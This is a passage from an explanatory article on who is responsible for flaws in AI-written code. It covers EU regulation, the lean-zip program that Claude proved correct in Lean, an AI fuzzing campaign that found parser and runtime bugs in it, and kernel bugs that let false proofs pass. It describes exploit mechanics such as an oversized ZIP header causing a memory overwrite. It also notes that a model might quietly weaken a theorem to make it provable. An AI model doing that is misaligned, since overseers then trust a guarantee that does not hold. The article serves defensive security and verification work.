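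Public counts may discourage labelling, because a company whose tool signs every commit can expect to top lists like the Radar's, while one whose tool leaves no mark will hardly appear. Publishing each tool's number of signed commits beside its number of flaws would reduce this unfairness but not remove it.

### Making the seller responsible

The law can hold someone responsible for a vulnerability without establishing who wrote the code. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. The Act defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Under that definition, a company can't avoid its duties by showing that an AI tool wrote the faulty function.

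Manufacturers must protect their products against unauthorised access, test them regularly and release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also check the components they take from others and repair flaws throughout a support period. Under the adopted text, these duties apply from 11 December 2027. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

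A separate EU directive on product liability lets people claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

Official advice on AI-written code similarly leaves responsibility with people. In 2024, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and BSI, recommended that developers check the code an assistant generates and be able to reproduce it themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged the industry to develop safeguards for vibe coding.

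These rules give companies a reason to find flaws but don't require anyone to record whether AI wrote the code. The Cyber Resilience Act also largely exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and the Radar can trace only open-source code. But a company that builds such code into a product it sells is responsible for the resulting product.

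## A proved compression program and the bugs outside the proof

A company responsible for every flaw in its product might want stronger evidence than tests and reviewers can give, such as a mathematical proof, which can cover every possible input. In early 2026, Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit Lean FRO, had Anthropic's Claude write a compression program called lean-zip and prove it correct. That April, another AI agent attacked the program and found two bugs, both outside the part that Claude had proved correct.

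lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. It is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for checking proofs. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, the work had four steps:

1. Claude wrote a clean, readable version of zlib in Lean.
2. The new version passed zlib's existing tests.
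3. Claude proved theorems about it, with little human guidance and no special training for this.
4. Work began on a faster version, along with a proof that it behaves identically to the first.

### Checking a proof by machine

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer usually does the checking.

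Slides by de Moura from May 2026 include a small example. A function sum(n) adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the claim is that 2 × sum(n) = n(n + 1) for every n. A tester could try n = 10 and get 110 on both sides, but could never try every number. The proof needs only two steps:

1. If n is 0, both sides are 0.
2. Suppose the claim is true for n. Then 2 × sum(n + 1) = 2(n + 1) + n(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), so it is also true for n + 1.

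The first step establishes the claim for 0, and the second extends it to 1, then 2, and so on for ever.

A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. People who rely on the result have to trust the kernel, but not the AI that wrote the proof. Rice's theorem still allows proofs like this about particular programs.

### The theorem in plain words

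Slightly simplified, the main theorem about lean-zip is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data,

for any data smaller than 2^30 bytes, or one gigabyte. The level is a setting for how hard the program tries to make the data smaller. In plain words, if you compress any data within the size limit, at any level, and then decompress the result, you get back exactly what you started with.

The size limit is a by-product of how Claude built the proof. Claude used "fuel", a cap on the number of steps, and set it high enough for one gigabyte. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. June 2026 slides about Lean include a newer version of the theorem, in which the user sets a maximum output size and the guarantee holds for any data that fits within it.

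Testing could not have established this, since there are far too many possible files to try.

### A program that returns its input unchanged

Here is a much simpler program that also satisfies the theorem:

```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data) = data
```

A compression program that leaves its input unchanged would always return the original, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that it does. Other useless or dangerous programs would satisfy the same theorem.

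| Program | Why the theorem holds | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Returns every input unchanged | The original comes back | It doesn't compress anything |
| Uses a private format | It can read its own files | No other program can read them |
| Runs out of memory on any file that its own compressor didn't make | The theorem covers only files from that compressor | Anyone can crash it by sending a file |

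lean-zip isn't like the first two, since it passed zlib's tests, but this theorem alone doesn't rule them out. The third matters most for security. The level can take 256 values, so for any given original, the theorem covers at most 256 compressed files. An attacker can give the decompressor any file at all.

The newer theorem leaves a similar gap. A maximum output size can protect against a tiny file that expands until it fills the computer's memory. But the theorem guarantees only that if the original data fits within the maximum, the program returns it. A decompressor that didn't enforce the maximum would also satisfy the theorem. Ruling that out would require proving that the output never exceeds the maximum, whatever the input.

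De Moura rightly writes that "a proof cannot be gamed" because it covers all inputs, but a program can still satisfy a weak specification without doing what anyone wanted. The specification gap is this difference between what a formal statement requires and what people meant, and no proof checker can detect it. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026), six kernels accepted a theorem whose wording did not match its advertised meaning.

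Having an AI translate the intended meaning into Lean doesn't remove the gap, since the translation may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than the halting problem.

### Four properties of a Zstandard decoder

A more detailed specification can leave gaps too. *We have proof automation now*, a July 2026 post on Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, described a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Langley built the decoder in Lean after seeing lean-zip.

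The decoder relies on a table. Each row stands for a symbol, and the next few bits of the file determine which row to go to next. The file supplies the probability of each symbol, and a function builds the table from these probabilities. Langley found that several AI models could prove, in about 20 minutes, that any table this function returns has four properties:

1. It has the right number of rows.
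2. Each symbol has the right number of rows for its probability.
3. No row leads to a row outside the table.
4. For each symbol and each row in the table, exactly one of the symbol's rows can lead there.

The third property helps with security because a decoder that followed a row number outside its table could read memory it shouldn't. The property covers every table the function returns, so unlike lean-zip's main theorem, it also applies to hostile files.

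Even so, a function that never returned a table would satisfy the theorem. So would one that built a correct table and then shuffled its rows, even though the decoder would then misread ordinary files. As with lean-zip, tests cover some of what the theorem leaves out. Langley ran the function on three sample tables from the Zstandard standard, which should reveal both mistakes.

### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

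Kiran Gopinathan carried out the attack on lean-zip and describes it on the blog *To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!*, in the post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was supposed to be correct and give up early.

Claude wrote 48 hostile files based on known kinds of zlib flaw. It also ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the program, including compression, decompression and archive reading. In 105,823,818 executions, the fuzzers found four inputs that crashed the program, and these revealed two bugs.

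One was a denial-of-service flaw, which lets an attacker stop a program from working. A ZIP archive includes a header that gives the compressed size of each file inside. lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size, as the ordinary `unzip` program does. An archive of only 156 bytes could crash the program if its header listed a size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. No theorems covered lean-zip's archive parser, the part that reads these headers.

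The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs some space for its own records. But a 64-bit number can't exceed 2^64 − 1, and anything larger starts again from zero. If an archive claims the largest possible size, the sum is

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 2^64 + 23,

which the computer stores as 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads the file's contents into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. This can be much more serious than a crash, because attackers can sometimes use such errors to run their own code.

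The bug was in every version of Lean 4. The Lean Language Reference's release notes for *Lean 4.28.1* (2026), dated 14 April, list a fix that makes the runtime report an out-of-memory error instead. The Lean team also added checks to similar calculations elsewhere in the runtime.

The hostile archive triggered the runtime bug through the same unchecked number that caused the denial of service. If the parser had compared that number with the archive's real size, the archive could not have triggered either bug. The proof was about compression, so it gave nobody a reason to look for this missing check. Qwen3-Coder's header function was similarly missing a check for line breaks.

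### How much credit does the proof deserve?

The fuzzers found no errors in the proved code. This is impressive but limited evidence for the proof, because they mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, while the main theorem is about getting the right data back.

Lean also prevents many memory errors by itself. It can require a programmer who wants the first byte of a list to prove that the list isn't empty. The archive parser, a rough comparison, had no theorems, yet the fuzzers found no memory errors in its own Lean code either. Claude, which did not know that any of the code was proved, credited Lean's rules with removing whole classes of flaw that had affected zlib for decades. So lean-zip might have done nearly as well on this test without its main theorem.

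Gopinathan concludes that verification works where people apply it, and compares lean-zip with CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. A 2011 study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but found some in its unverified front end.

Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about whether the blog post's title was fair. One objected that the title implied a flaw in the proof, when the more serious bug was in the runtime. Another replied that the compression tool was verified and did have bugs.

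The first commenter is right about the proof, but the second commenter's point matters more to users. Someone who opens a ZIP file with lean-zip runs the parser and the runtime as well as the proved code, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one of them. The proof still helps engineers, who can spend less time on the proved functions and more on everything around them.

To do that, the engineer has to know which code the proof covers, and both sides made this harder to tell. De Moura wrote in his slides that the AI "proved the code correct". Gopinathan described the stripped-down program as "purely the verified code", even though it included the unproved archive parser.

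A similar dispute broke out over several cryptographic libraries from the company CE Labs. In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), a rival account of the affair, Symbolic Software reports publishing five vulnerabilities in them. CE Labs replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Customers of such a library could be vulnerable even if CE Labs is right.

De Moura's longer-term answer is to prove every component correct against a shared specification. He argues that the combination is then correct too, which is not true of components that have only passed their own tests. lean-zip shows how demanding that condition is. Its decompressor had a proof, but the parser that passed data to it had no specification, so there was no parser proof to combine with the decompressor's.

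### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

Proofs also depend on the program that checks them, such as Lean. Anthropic's real Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but in September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits showed that Lean could be made to accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the same theorem.

Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the problem to a function that extracts part of a text. For a request for one byte at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical definition of the function gives an empty text, but the compiled version, which the computer runs, returned the whole text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction.

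The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it was not in the kernel. It could produce a false proof only with the `native_decide` feature, which lets Lean run compiled code and accept the answer without proving it. Lean records this as an additional axiom, or assumption. Anyone can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and the list for the false proof included one that an ordinary proof would not have.

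The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. There is no sign that the bug affected lean-zip, but such a mismatch is a concern for any proved program because theorems describe the logical definition, while users run the compiled version. If the two differ, the proof doesn't cover what the user's computer does.

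### Checking the checkers

A bug in the kernel is more serious because it can make a false proof look ordinary. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce and then published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for changing numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plainly false statement and reported it, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later. Someone writing a proof in good faith would be unlikely to trigger this bug, because exploiting it required bypassing the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions for the kernel.

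Lean users can also recheck a proof with an independent kernel, such as nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. A week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof too, because of an unrelated bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) therefore advised anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. But within days, on 1 August, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them.

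According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda has since caught both of the false proofs that OpenAI's agent built from one kernel bug, but it accepted a false proof based on another bug. The same release fixed a memory error in the runtime that could also lead the official kernel to accept a false proof. Because lean-zip and the program that checks its proof share this runtime, a flaw in it could undermine both.

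Independent kernels help most if they have little in common. In July, the kernel lean4lean had the same bug as the official one because its author had carried over that part of the design. Similarly, all eight AI reviewers missed the same 23 flaws.

Lean now makes these comparisons easier. In October, De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would include four additional kernels and a command that runs them all. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the compiler and runtime it relies on. The team also used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to exist in both languages' compilers.

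These precautions matter more when an AI writes the proof, because it may produce something that passes the check but isn't a real proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it. But even a perfect kernel would have accepted lean-zip's theorem and left both of the bugs Gopinathan found in place.

### Building security in

In *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, Livshits (2026) argues that developers should stop relying on one AI to check another's code. The most dangerous flaws tend to be reachable only through long chains of unlikely conditions. Any limited search will miss some of them, so finding none is weak evidence that none exist. An attacker with a stronger model or more patience can look where the first search didn't, and next year's models may break code that withstands today's.

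Livshits likes formal proof in principle but doubts that it suits developers who let an AI write their code. In Astrogator, one system he discusses, the user confirms a precise description of what the code should do, and the system checks the code against it. In a test with 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A person has to deal with the remaining cases, and Livshits thinks someone who habitually accepts every change will do this badly.

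Livshits would prefer hard rules that limit what a model can write. For example, the code would have to check that a position in a list exists before accessing it, and make any text safe before putting it on a web page. Most models make such rules difficult to enforce because they write from beginning to end, and halfway through a function nobody can tell whether a later line will clean the user's input. Livshits therefore hopes to use diffusion models, which produce a whole program at once, but his paper only argues for this approach and includes no experiment.

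lean-zip supports part of this argument. Lean's own rules are a form of security by construction, and they seem to have kept memory errors out of even the unproved parser. The repair to the runtime was similar, since the team added checks to all the relevant calculations and not just the one that Claude had exploited. The runtime bug also illustrates Livshits's warning about future models. It had been in every version of Lean 4 until an AI agent went looking for it.

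But that agent was one AI checking another's work, and in one night it found flaws that neither the language nor the proof had prevented. Livshits accepts that AI can find such flaws, but he objects to treating a search that finds none as a guarantee that none exist. The lean-zip case gives developers a good reason to use languages with strict rules while continuing to attack the resulting programs.

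A hard rule also helps only if someone thinks of it first. A rule that programs must check any size they read from a file would have prevented the denial of service, and the fix could be as short as the one or two lines that Livshits says are typical. Constrained decoding, described earlier, also depends on someone thinking of the rule.

Some flaws cannot be covered by a general rule. The lookup without an owner condition is flawed only if the items are private, so a rule requiring the condition everywhere would break a public catalogue.

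### Who writes the specification?

A developer could specify the private lookup like this, where u is the user, i is the item name and r is any row in the database:

r is in lookup(u, i) only if owner(r) = u.

This is a security specification, since it limits what the program may reveal. A lookup that never returned anything would satisfy it, so the developer also needs to require that users can find their own items. Both requirements fit in one statement:

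r is in lookup(u, i) if and only if owner(r) = u and name(r) = i.

Nobody could prove the flawed lookup correct against this specification. But if the developer forgot the owner in the specification too, and wrote only name(r) = i, the flawed lookup would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a proof that the vulnerable code was correct.

An AI can write the specification as well as the code. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Claude wrote the theorem statements, the main definitions and most of the proofs for a cryptographic protocol, under human supervision. Succinct told Claude never to change a definition or theorem statement without explicit instructions. This is sensible, because a model that can't prove a theorem might otherwise make it easier to prove. The rule doesn't help if the original statement was incomplete, and a model that leaves a requirement out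 of the code could leave it out of the specification too.

People therefore need to be able to read the specification, and some specifications are much easier to read than others. De Moura's slides list two theorems about Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who may access what. Cedar denies a request if any rule forbids it, and allows a request only if at least one rule permits it. A manager with no training in logic could understand both theorems and object if they were wrong. The four properties of Langley's Zstandard table are much harder to judge, even in plain words. Langley had to read one section of the format's standard half a dozen times before he felt he understood it.

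De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications to people who can't read them. That would help, but those people would depend on the explanation. When Leith checked Claude's explanations of how existing code worked, about one in ten was wrong. If an explanation included an owner condition that the specification lacked, because the reader would expect one, it would hide the gap the reader was looking for.

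Cedar's theorems also have limits. Amazon proves them about a model in Lean, while its customers use a program written in Rust. To check that the two agree, Amazon runs about 100 million random tests every night and won't release a version unless the proofs and tests are up to date. The theorems guarantee that Cedar applies customers' rules correctly, but the customers write those rules. If a shop's rules let every user see every order, Cedar will allow it.
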